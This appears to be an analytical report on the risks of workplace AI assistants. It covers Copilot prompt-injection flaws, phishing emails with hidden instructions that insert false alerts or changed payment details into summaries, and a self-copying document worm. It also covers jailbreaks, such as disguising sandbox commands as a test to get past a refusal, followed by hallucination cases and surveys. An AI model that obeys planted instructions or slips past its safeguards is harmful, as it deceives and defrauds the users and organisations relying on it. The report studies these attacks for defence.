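SearchLeak has published severity ratings of critical, high and medium. Microsoft's official advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), gives it Microsoft's own label of "Critical". It also gives a score of 6.5 out of 10, which counts as medium, under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula for rating flaws.

The "high" rating comes from a second organization that applied the same formula and got 7.5. CVEfeed's page of the same title (2026) lists the inputs behind both scores, which differ only on whether the victim has to do something. Microsoft entered that the victim does. SearchLeak needed a click, so Microsoft's 6.5 is the right score.

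Microsoft's label and the CVSS score can also rank flaws in opposite orders. A Copilot flaw from March 2026, described below, scored 7.1, higher than SearchLeak, but Microsoft labelled it only "Important", one step below SearchLeak's "Critical". Neither the label nor the score measures how likely an attack is.

### Did anyone use these flaws?

No criminal is known to have used EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch or ReLeak. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported that Microsoft had found no evidence that EchoLeak had been exploited. Microsoft's advisory lists SearchLeak as not exploited. Varonis saw no evidence of attacks using CoSnitch, and Cato knew of none using ReLeak.

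Microsoft's statement carries more weight than a security company's because the stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's servers. Once Microsoft knew the pattern, it could in principle search its records for similar earlier requests. A security company can usually see only its own tests and its customers' systems. Victims would have had little to report, since the attacks left an ordinary-looking answer on the screen and sent the data through Microsoft's own services.

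Others also had time to find these flaws before they were fixed. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and eight months to fix CoSnitch, which Varonis had reported in December 2025. Varonis and Cato both got data out through Bing, and Rubrik and Cato both got around the code sandbox's isolation. If two companies can find the same weak spot within a few months, a well-funded criminal group probably could too. The absence of known attacks is good evidence that these flaws did not cause large, easily noticed thefts, but weaker evidence that nobody used them quietly against a few targets.

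Most of the finders work for companies that sell security products, including Aim, Cato, Varonis, Rubrik (Lahav's employer) and Permiso, whose work on email summaries comes next. This is little reason to doubt that the flaws existed, because Microsoft assigned them identifiers and changed its software in response to the reports, but it is a better reason to be cautious about how the companies describe the danger. Varonis, for example, introduces CoSnitch as an attack that takes data "from enterprises", although the flaw was in the consumer product. Companies also have little commercial reason to publish failed attacks, so a success rate can't be calculated from the published ones.

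### False alerts inside a trusted summary

An attacker can deceive the reader without having a way to send data out. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026, describes emails that made Copilot add a false security alert to its summary. The emails looked routine, with the instructions hidden from the human reader. The summary began with an accurate account of the message and ended with a warning about a sign-in from an unrecognized device, followed by a link for securing the account.

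Many employees have learned to distrust a warning like that in an email from a stranger, but they have had no such training about Copilot's summary panel, where the same words appear in Microsoft's layout beside true sentences. Permiso argues that the summary gives the attacker credibility that the email lacked. This is plausible, but Permiso tested the assistant, not its readers, so it did not measure how many more people would click.

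Permiso compared three places where an employee can ask for a summary. Outlook's "Summarize" button detected an obvious injection and stopped, but it became less predictable when the email was longer and more natural. The Copilot chat pane in Outlook usually resisted the injection better, but it also sometimes followed the injected instructions. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to produce a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end. Permiso doesn't say how many times it tried each one, so the ranking is tentative, but it suggests that testing Copilot in Outlook doesn't show how it will behave in Teams.

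In one test, the planted text also made Copilot search the user's recent Teams messages and put material from them into the link under the false alert. A user who clicked to "verify" an account would have sent that material to the attacker.

Permiso reported the problem on January 23, 2026, and Microsoft finished its fix on March 11. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's assessment that the flaw had not been exploited and that exploitation was "less likely". The rating of 7.1 is higher than SearchLeak's because it includes a small loss of integrity, meaning an attacker could alter information as well as read it. "Small" refers to how many things an attacker can change, but changing even one bank account can be very expensive for the victim.

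It is unclear how much the fix covers. According to Permiso's timeline, Microsoft traced the problem partly to how some apps displayed text and handled links. Changing that would make a false alert with a button less dangerous, but it wouldn't prevent a summary from giving Halden's payment date as 12 March instead of 26 March, because that sentence contains no link and needs no special formatting. Microsoft may also have changed how the model treats hidden instructions, but the timeline doesn't establish this.

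The technique has also worked on Gemini for Workspace. Permiso points to earlier work by 0DIN, which got Gemini to add a similar false warning to an email summary. Both demonstrations show that a deployed assistant can do this, but neither they nor the *LLMail-Inject* contest measured how often it happens.

Planted text may also spread from one document to another. In July 2026, a warning circulated about a Word "worm" (an attack that copies itself) that could get into Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, an article on CoSnitch, points readers to it. The planted text would instruct the assistant to repeat it in the next document it writes, and a colleague who later asked the assistant about that document would spread it further. An outsider would need to reach only one file. Each copy would have an employee as its author, so a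 rule against trusting outside senders would not catch it.

### Planted instructions in criminals' email

Criminals have started to write phishing emails that target AI assistants as well as employees. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on one that the email security company Barracuda described in October 2026. The message looked like internal correspondence because the same mailbox appeared as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation. It also carried an attachment meant for the human reader. The attachment was locked with a password, which kept security software from inspecting it, and the message supplied the password.

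The hidden text gave the attacker a second chance to reach the recipient. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might still present it as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox, and so lead the recipient back to the attachment.

Another of Barracuda's real-world examples closely resembles the Halden theft. An invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a priority action to its summary, with changed payment details for the vendor. An employee who worked from the summary would have sent the money to the attacker. Barracuda recommends that a person approve every payment and every change to a vendor's details. This would stop the attack even if the assistant followed the instructions, provided the person checks the details somewhere other than the summary.

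These examples show that people are attempting such attacks, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was, and Mascellino reports no victim who lost money because an assistant repeated the hidden text. Even a full count of such emails would leave the damage very uncertain. Suppose criminals send 10,000 invoices with hidden instructions and filters stop nine in ten. If a tenth of the remaining recipients ask for a summary, the assistant follows the hidden instructions 5% of the time, and a fifth of those who read the resulting false instruction pay, the criminals get one payment. Doubling each of the last three rates gives eight payments from the same 10,000 emails. Counts of instructions planted on web pages have the same limit, because assistants may never read many of them.

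Successful cases would also be easy to misclassify. If an employee sent money to a false account, it would look like ordinary invoice fraud, which is common. The investigator would find the false invoice and might never ask whether the employee had read it or only Copilot's summary of it.

### Jailbreaks by customers and employees

Customers carried out the famous jailbreaks of business chatbots. In December 2023 a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, got its chatbot to agree with anything a customer said and to call its answers binding. He then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted, but the dealer did not sell him the car. In January 2024 a British customer of the delivery company DPD was getting no help from its chatbot with a missing parcel, so he got it to swear at him and write a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed an error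 after a system update and switched off the AI part of the service.

Both cases are dated, since the models behind those chatbots are several generations old. They also provide little evidence about offices, because the chatbots served the public and the people who talked to them posted the results as jokes. If DPD's explanation is right, its case may not have been much of a jailbreak, since the update could have removed the rule that the customer appeared to break. The Chevrolet case is closer to a workplace risk because it ended in a promise the company had never authorized.

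Security researchers produced the clearest published jailbreaks of Copilot itself. While preparing ChatMate, Lahav's team found that Copilot refused to run commands that inspected its sandbox, but ran the same commands when the team disguised them as a harmless performance test. Occasionally, Copilot examined the disguised commands first and refused to run them. The bypass resembles the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described, since only the form of the request had changed.

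Varonis researchers found CoSnitch by questioning Copilot itself. They asked how a link might run a prompt automatically, and Copilot said this was impossible and explained why. They based each new question on the previous explanation. Eventually Copilot named an undocumented setting and said it no longer worked, but the setting still worked. No single question was obviously improper, and an employee curious about a company's internal rules could use the same method.

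There is almost no public evidence about ordinary employees jailbreaking workplace assistants. Software can log suspected attempts, but no employer appears to have published how often its staff get an internal assistant to break a rule, or what they do with the result. Security companies have an incentive to report injection flaws, since a finding can earn them an identifier from Microsoft and a conference talk. An employer that catches someone getting an assistant to write a false excuse to a supplier has a personnel matter and good reason to keep it private. An employee who succeeds is unlikely to mention it, and the supplier who receives the email about the bank's transfer system can't tell that an assistant first refused to write it.

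## Cases in which false AI text reached a decision

Public records show how a few false AI statements got from the tool to the people who acted on them. The fullest record concerns West Midlands Police in England. In 2025 the force argued for barring supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a game in Birmingham, and its written case cited a match that never took place.

### The match that never took place

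Maccabi were due to play Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot to look up when Maccabi had last played in Britain. Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, described what happened next in a letter to Parliament. The manager emailed the result that day to the silver commander, who planned the operation, and it went into the commander's plan. On 17 September the manager repeated the result at the first meeting of the gold group, which set the strategy.

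The result was a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The police later included it in a report to Birmingham's safety advisory group, a council-run panel that advises on safety at sports grounds. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) listed the match first among eight inaccuracies in that report. Cooke was then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, and someone from the force told his inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination". Neither Guildford nor Cooke gives the wording of the search or says which version of Copilot the manager used, so it may not have been the workplace product.

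The invented match did not cause the original ban. The advisory group decided to exclude Maccabi's supporters on 16 October. The police's spoken briefings up to then contained inaccuracies, but the match was not one of them. It appeared in the written report for the group's meeting on 24 October, which was supposed to consider the ban afresh after public criticism.

Copilot may still have influenced the first decision. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee reports in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that some of the force's claims about disorder in Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query. Maccabi had played Ajax there in November 2024, and the force's view of that night was the "tipping point" for its recommendation. The gold commander included some of this material in a letter to the advisory group on 10 October, six days before the ban.

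The later report included the claim that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told Cooke that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The force had already reviewed the official Dutch reports, which confirmed this.

Some of the report's problems did not come from Copilot. It put the number of officers who had policed the Amsterdam match at 5,000. Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had used 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 when talking about a different match in Paris. Guildford later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the habit of favoring information that fits an existing view, had affected the force's assessment. An officer who already expected trouble from Maccabi's fans had little reason to question a search result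 that seemed to support that view.

Several checks could have caught the invented match. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating material, but some of the report bypassed it, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The force had not authorized anyone to use Copilot, so it probably had no procedure for checking Copilot's answers. In a Commons debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker for the committee called it "extraordinary" that nobody had compared the information with other sources.

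The advisory group was a further safeguard. Its chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", but the Home Affairs Committee found that the group did not challenge the police enough. The members had some excuse, because the sentence about West Ham had passed through an email, a plan and a briefing before they saw it, and it reached them as police intelligence.

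The errors began to come to light after the report was leaked and *The Sunday Times* reported on 23 November that Dutch police did not recognize parts of it. Guildford told the committee on 1 December that the West Ham reference came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He learned about the Copilot search on 9 January, 18 weeks after it took place, while the force was answering Cooke's inquiry. Others in the force already knew about it. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it but criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

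Guildford retired that month. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, said it would continue to look into his actions (IOPC, 2026). In August the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

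### Books that the author had never written

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for welfare recipients. The department agreed that Deloitte could use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyze the system's code, which was a different task from the one that went wrong.

Just before delivering the report, Deloitte's staff also used AI for two editing jobs, which Deloitte described in a letter of 2 September 2025 that Australia's Department of Finance later released. They asked the AI to shorten a finished summary of a court case. They also gave it their draft citations and full list of sources and asked it to complete the citations in the required style.

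A request to "complete" a citation can lead a model to invent details missing from the list, such as a plausible title or page range. This risk is easy to miss in both jobs because the model had the material in its context. The 237-page report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages, but she confirmed that neither existed. Fortune (2025) reported that it also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

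Another citation, to an article by Terry Carney, had the right author, journal, volume and year but the wrong title. According to a journalist's inquiry released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte cited the article to support a point about software design, but the article was about conditions on welfare payments. Even with the correct title, the source would therefore not have supported the sentence citing it, and a reviewer who only checked that each source existed would have missed this.

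Deloitte had a rule that staff must review AI output against its sources. In its September letter, the firm said that reviewers had done so and corrected some errors but missed others. In October its chief executive apologized to the department and wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). If reviewers looked at the citations and missed the false ones, Deloitte needs a better way of reviewing, but if they skipped the review, it needs to enforce its existing rule.

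The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the report in July, apparently without noticing the errors either. On 22 August, a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* contacted the department and Deloitte on behalf of a welfare academic. Chris Rudge of Sydney University told Fortune that he had alerted the media to a report "full of fabricated references". The department's correspondence shows that the journalist wrote again five days later about errors in the report's case citations. Deloitte then reviewed the whole report and found more errors.

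Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had explained the errors to its client, but the client replied that Deloitte had apologized for "poorly transcribed" citations and never mentioned AI. Deloitte admitted that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive put the contract's original value at about A$440,000, so Deloitte lost roughly 22% of its fee. The firm maintained that none of the corrections affected its findings. That may well be true of findings drawn from the system's code, but it is harder to accept for any legal argument that relied on a nonexistent book, unless Deloitte had other support for it. No released document shows that the department changed a welfare decision because of a false citation, so the errors can be shown to have reached only the decisions to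 accept, pay for and publish the report.

Deloitte sent the department a letter listing the changes in the corrected version. The firm said that the methodology sections now disclosed the agreed use of AI for the technical work, but it listed no disclosure of the two editing jobs, which had caused the errors.

### Notes about people's lives

Social workers in the UK have started using AI tools that transcribe conversations and help write up notes. In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, published a study based on interviews with 39 social workers from 17 councils. Many of them said the tools saved time, but they disagreed widely about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight (Eichler, 2026, *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*).

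That disagreement matters because these notes can influence decisions about someone's care. If a social worker assumes that a manager will check the notes, and the manager assumes that the social worker already has, a false sentence can enter the file unchecked. In *Scribe and prejudice*, written for the institute, Parker (2026) warned that poor review could have serious consequences. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*, the institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch" and said that nobody was fully assessing risks such as hallucination.

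The study has an advantage over the police and Deloitte cases because the researchers interviewed ordinary users instead of waiting for a scandal. But social workers can describe only the errors they noticed, and 39 interviews cannot show what share of notes contain errors. The study is better evidence of confusion about responsibility than of how much harm has followed.

In June 2026 Alex Murray, head of the national PoliceAI centre, said that several police forces had been told to stop drafting court statements with AI because of doubts about its reliability. He knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse. Around the same time, Derbyshire Police began a criminal investigation into an officer accused of using AI to create evidential material in several cases, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026).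 The alleged offense, perverting the course of justice, is deliberate, so even if the allegation is true, the officer would not have been trusting a hallucination.

### Who answers for a chatbot's false statement

An older Canadian case deals with who pays when an automated answer misleads someone outside the organization. Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the week, but did not get the refund because Air Canada did not allow applications after travel.

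The chatbot may not have used generative AI. The exchange took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The case is therefore poor evidence about hallucination, though its reasoning about responsibility is still useful.

The chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the truth there and that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). It held that a company must take reasonable care that its statements are accurate, whether they come from a fixed page or a chatbot. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

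The tribunal hears small claims, and its rulings do not bind other courts. Moffatt was a consumer, and a court might expect more caution from a business. Air Canada also cited terms in its contract but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it. Still, the reasoning should worry an employer that lets an assistant answer outsiders. If an assistant told Halden Castings that its €48,000 would arrive on 12 March, the employer would be unwise to rely on a link to the correct date as its defense.

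### How the errors came to light

Each of these errors contradicted a source that someone could have consulted before acting.

| False text | What would have exposed it | What brought it to light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | West Ham's results for that date | Outside scrutiny of a leaked police report |
| Maccabi fans threw people into a river | Official Dutch reports that the force already had | Dutch police disputed it |
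| Two books by Lisa Burton Crawford | A library catalogue, or an email to her | An academic, through a journalist |
| Refunds available after travel | The page linked in the chatbot's answer | Air Canada refused the customer's refund |

None of these checks required knowledge of AI, and looking up one football result takes a minute. Knowing which sentence to look up is harder. A reviewer with hundreds of footnotes sees nothing odd about a book called *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion*, while a specialist in welfare law may know that its supposed author never wrote it. The outsiders in these cases knew the subject or had a stake in the answer. Dutch commanders had been responsible for policing the match, and Moffatt had lost several hundred dollars.

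Apple suspended its AI summaries of news notifications in January 2025, after they had turned real headlines into false ones and displayed them under the publishers' names. The BBC could recognize a false headline attributed to it, but most people who received it on their phones could not.

Outsiders could show that a statement was false, but they needed insiders to establish that AI had produced it. If someone from the force had not named Copilot in an interview, people might have accepted Guildford's account of a Google search and attributed the error about the match to ordinary carelessness. Deloitte's false citations looked more suspicious, because people rarely invent whole books by accident, but only Deloitte knew which tools its staff had used and for what. If an error looks like a typing mistake, such as a payment date that is wrong by two weeks, probably nobody would ask whether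 AI had produced it.

### Errors that never become cases

All the cases in the table involve false statements. None involves an otherwise accurate summary that left out a warning, even though researchers who checked meeting summaries by hand found omissions far more often than false statements. One would expect this if cases come to light because an outsider looks something up, since anyone can search for a book that does not exist, but an omission leaves no false sentence to check.

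The documented cases are also limited to those that attracted publicity. Deloitte's report was on a government website, and its letters became public because Australian law gives people a right to request official documents. A private client with the same report might have negotiated a discount and said nothing. The police report leaked during a national controversy. An academic, a newspaper or a parliamentary committee is unlikely to examine the minutes of an ordinary company meeting. Lawyers and consultants tell anecdotes about notetakers that recorded the wrong decision, but without a named company or a transcript, these are useful mainly as ideas for what to test.

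For these reasons, the cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Three published errors would imply about 300 in total if one in a hundred comes to light, or about 30,000 if one in ten thousand does. Calculating a rate would also require the number of documents that people had written with AI, which employers rarely publish. A rise in reported cases could reflect more errors or just more checking, because journalists who remember the Deloitte case now have a reason to search other consultants' reports for invented references.

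The cases also lack a comparison with people working without AI, whose mistakes seldom make news. The Air Canada decision itself contains two arithmetic mistakes. Moffatt's fares of C$794.98 and C$845.38 add up to C$1,640.36, but the decision gives C$1,630.36. It also gives the reduced fare to Toronto as C$474.23, though the parts add up to C$464.23. Together, these mistakes made Moffatt's damages C$20 too low.

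## Workplace trials and surveys of employees

Employers can learn about everyday AI errors by giving staff an assistant and asking them what went wrong, whereas scandals reveal only the errors that someone had a reason to look for. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) describes one such trial.

### A trial that asked about hallucinations

The department issued 1,000 Copilot licences for October to December 2024, about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. In November it asked licence holders to record a week's use in a diary and answer questions about the pilot. It analyzed 300 diaries, a response rate of 32%. Volunteers wrote 82% of them.

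One question asked whether, in their time using Copilot, people had "encountered any false or misleading information presented as fact".

| Answer | Share of the 300 diaries |
| --- | --- |
| No | 43% |
| Yes | 22% |
| No answer given | 22% |
| Don't know | 11% |
| Had not used Copilot | 3% |

Of those who answered yes or no, 34% had seen a false or misleading statement. The department could not tell why so many people left the question blank. They may not have known how to recognize a hallucination, not remembered whether they had seen one, or preferred not to say.

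Both percentages are shares of people, so they are much higher than the share of outputs in which anyone noticed a hallucination. Licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions over the whole pilot, or about 45 by the week of the diary. If 22% of people noticed at least one false statement in 45 actions, and every action carried the same risk, then users noticed a false statement about once every 180 actions. The 34% figure gives about once every 110. These estimates are rough because people who returned a diary may have used Copilot more than others did.

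Both estimates are below 1%, while the best model on Vectara's harder leaderboard a year later had a hallucination rate of 3.3%. Part of the gap probably comes from the tasks, since correcting the tone of an email gives a model little opportunity to invent anything. Users may also have missed many errors, but the trial can't show how much each explanation contributed.

The question is also poorly suited to detecting omissions, since a user who noticed that a summary had left something out could reasonably have answered "no". Transcribing or summarizing meetings was the most common use, accounting for 234 of the 1,424 tasks in the diaries.

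In 48% of the meeting tasks and 51% of the emails, users said they had spent less time on quality checks than they would have without Copilot. This could mean that Copilot's text needed less correction or that people checked it less carefully. Some interviewees said they might not review an output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it.

In a small part of the evaluation that did not depend on users noticing errors, eleven staff members completed set tasks with or without Copilot, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used it. Summaries of reports scored 4 out of 5 for accuracy with Copilot and 2.5 without. In Excel, Copilot users scored lower than the others, at 1.5 against 2.7. Only three people with Copilot and two without it did the summarizing task, so one unusually careless participant could have produced the difference in summary scores.

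### Errors that users don't notice

A user who misses an error cannot report it. Suppose an assistant writes 300 summaries in a month, 10% of them contain an error, and users notice a third of the faulty ones. They report 10 of the 30, a rate of 3.3%. Several quite different offices could report similar figures:

| Summaries with an error | Share of faulty summaries that users notice | Reported error rate |
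| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3% | All | 3.3% |
| 10% | One third | 3.3% |
| 10% | Two thirds | 6.7% |
| 5% | Two thirds | 3.3% |

If the office in the second row trains its staff to check more carefully, it could move to the third row, and the assistant would appear to make twice as many errors as before. If the office then buys an assistant that makes half as many errors, it moves to the fourth row, and the reported rate returns to its original level even though both the staff and the assistant have improved.

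Asking people whether they have ever seen an error makes the answers even harder to interpret. If errors are independent, then with the 10% error rate and one-third detection rate, a person who reads 20 summaries has an 88% chance of receiving at least one faulty summary but only a 49% chance of noticing one. About three quarters of the people who honestly answer "no" will have received a faulty summary. The 43% "no" rate in the British trial is therefore weak evidence of how many people Copilot misled.

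Checking an AI's draft is difficult partly because the task has no natural end. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an argument by Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech. She argues that people usually know when their own writing is finished, but when they check an AI's draft, they have to decide when to stop without knowing whether it contains an error, what kind of error to look for or where to look.

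Users can also report errors that aren't there. An accounts clerk who hasn't heard that a payment was postponed might flag the correct new date as a hallucination. The true error rate could therefore be lower than the self-reported rate, although missed errors are probably the larger problem when few people check closely.

Surveys of the time people spend on corrections have a similar weakness, because people can fix only the mistakes they find. Research by Workday, a business software company, found that regular AI users lost almost 40% of their productivity gains to fixing AI's mistakes, HR Dive reports. By this measure, a firm's productivity would appear to improve if it stopped checking AI's work.

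An employer can get a better estimate by having someone compare a random sample of summaries with their sources, including summaries that nobody complained about. The reviewer will miss some errors too, but experiments with texts that contain known errors can measure how many.

### Other government trials

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers a larger British trial, which ran from October 2024 to March 2025. The department surveyed all 3,549 staff with licences and received 1,716 responses. It also received 2,535 responses from staff without licences, so it could compare the two groups while adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI.

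Of the Copilot users, 73% said the quality of their work had improved. After the adjustments, users rated their work 0.49 points higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale. The department did not assign licences at random, but the adjusted comparison makes it less likely that the difference merely reflects who got one.

It doesn't solve the problem of unnoticed errors, because both groups rated their own work. An employee who sends a well-written summary with the wrong payment date will probably rate it highly unless someone points out the mistake. Many users told the department that Copilot's text still needed human editing and judgment.

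In the Australian government's 2024 trial of Copilot, 61% of managers surveyed could not confidently identify Copilot's output, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*. Without knowing which documents Copilot helped write, managers can't judge how often it makes mistakes. The agency also found that the time staff spent checking and editing Copilot's output offset some of the time it saved.

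The Australian Securities and Investments Commission used a more direct method in early 2024, asking assessors to score summaries by its staff and by an AI model, Meta's Llama 2, without telling them that AI had written any. The staff's summaries scored higher. Llama 2 is many generations out of date, so the result is now only of historical interest. The method would still work with a current assistant, and it doesn't depend on users noticing their own mistakes.

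### How many people say they check

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey in which the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG asked workers whether they checked AI output. The full survey reached over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). They included more than 32,000 workers, according to the school's *Media and Events* page.

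The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that 66% of employees who used AI had relied on its output without evaluating it. In the Australian results from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 57% had "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy", and 59% had "made mistakes in their work due to AI". The 59% includes only people who knew of or suspected a mistake. Neither figure measures the share of outputs that went unchecked.

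*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. An open question about whether, why and how people checked AI results received 890 usable answers. In 75% of these, people said they checked at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always checked. This is compatible with the results above, because the same person can check some outputs and rely on others unchecked.

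The sample represented the general public, and fewer than half of respondents used generative AI for work, but their reasons for checking or not checking its output are still relevant to offices. Some checked because they were sending the result to a client or didn't want to look stupid in front of colleagues. One who didn't check said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

In 11% of answers, people said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that these people may skip checking when an output's only errors are hard to spot. The false Halden summaries contain such errors.

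Staff may not check every AI response even when their employer requires it. One respondent under such a rule described using another tool to check "the responses that seem suspect". An employer that counted this person as complying could overestimate how many errors its staff would catch.

### Poor work passed to colleagues

The person who receives an AI-written document may notice problems that the sender missed. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports a September 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, which the company ran with Stanford's Social Media Lab. In the survey, 40% said they had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance, in the previous month. BetterUp sells a coaching platform and promotes it as a remedy on the same page.

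Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, quotes the survey's wording. Respondents were given a description of work "that you believe is AI-generated" and that appears to complete a task but is "actually unhelpful, low quality", or seems to show too little effort by the sender. They were then asked, "how much of the work you received from colleagues fits this description?" Their average answer was 15%.

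This is much broader than asking about factual errors. A long, dull report with every fact right could count as workslop, while a concise summary with a false date probably wouldn't unless the recipient knew the date. Respondents also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI. Collins points out that the survey recorded only the bad work people noticed, not how much good AI-assisted work they received. The survey also cannot show whether the same colleagues would have sent better work without AI.

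*Workslop*, a preprint based on a survey of 962 full-time US desk workers, found that 52.7% had sent some workslop, while 38% had received any from colleagues. One explanation is that recipients often don't recognize it or don't realize that it came from an AI. But the gap is only weak evidence that recipients overlook workslop, because several senders may have sent theirs to the same colleague or to people outside the company.

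Admission rates also depend heavily on how people are asked. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that 18% of people using AI at work admitted sending low-quality AI content, about a third of the preprint's figure.

Recipients could judge AI's mistakes better if senders said when they had used it, but earlier research cited in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) found that disclosing AI use reduced other people's trust in those who disclosed it. The paper's own survey of 1,534 Microsoft employees covered the qualities people want in human and AI co-workers, so it doesn't provide an error rate.

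Internal audits can find errors that both senders and recipients missed. *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that 26% of executives said audits had found AI errors that had reached the board or people outside the company. If the same executives answered both questions, at least 10% were among both the 84% who trusted AI's accuracy and the 26% who knew of such errors. The 26% is a share of executives, so it doesn't measure how many documents had errors, and it misses errors at companies that never audit their AI output.

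### Governance worries, injections and jailbreaks

Compliance managers have to account for what everyone in the firm sends, so they see a different part of the problem. *Theta Lake survey* (English, 2025) summarizes answers from 500 IT and compliance leaders in financial services. English is a director at Theta Lake, which sells software for supervising and archiving workplace communications and so benefits if firms believe their current controls are inadequate.

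Nearly all respondents (99%) said their firms planned to introduce or expand AI features in their communication tools, and 81% planned this for meeting notetakers and summaries. Challenges with AI governance and data security were almost as common, at 88%. The main ones were:

- ensuring that AI-generated content is accurate and complies with regulations (47%);
- detecting whether AI output has exposed confidential data (45%);
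- identifying risky behavior by people using AI tools (41%);
- tracking where problematic AI content goes and who receives it (40%).

These answers are good evidence of what compliance managers worry about, but they don't show how often these problems happen. A firm with excellent monitoring might report more difficulties than one that has never checked for them.

None of the survey figures above directly measures prompt injection or attempts by staff to jailbreak an assistant. "Risky behavior" could include a jailbreak, but it could also mean pasting a client's details into the wrong tool. The Australian results from the University of Melbourne and KPMG are slightly more relevant, since 44% said they had used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines. But that group could include an employee who used an unapproved chatbot to correct a letter and never tried to get around a safeguard.

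A survey could measure jailbreak attempts if people trusted it to protect them. In one established technique, each respondent is asked whether they have tried a jailbreak and privately tosses a coin. They answer "yes" if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone. If 54% of a large group answer "yes", about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 4% came from the half who told the truth, so roughly 8% of staff have tried a jailbreak.

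Asking employees whether they have seen a prompt injection attack would not work, because the victim of an attack like EchoLeak could honestly say no. An employer would need to search the assistant's logs and the emails it retrieved.

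## Experiments on whether people catch the errors

In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors would correct an AI's mistakes before sending its drafts to patients, a task much like approving a drafted work email. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the experiment, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained a serious error. One misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

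In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-written drafts containing four errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. The average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts.

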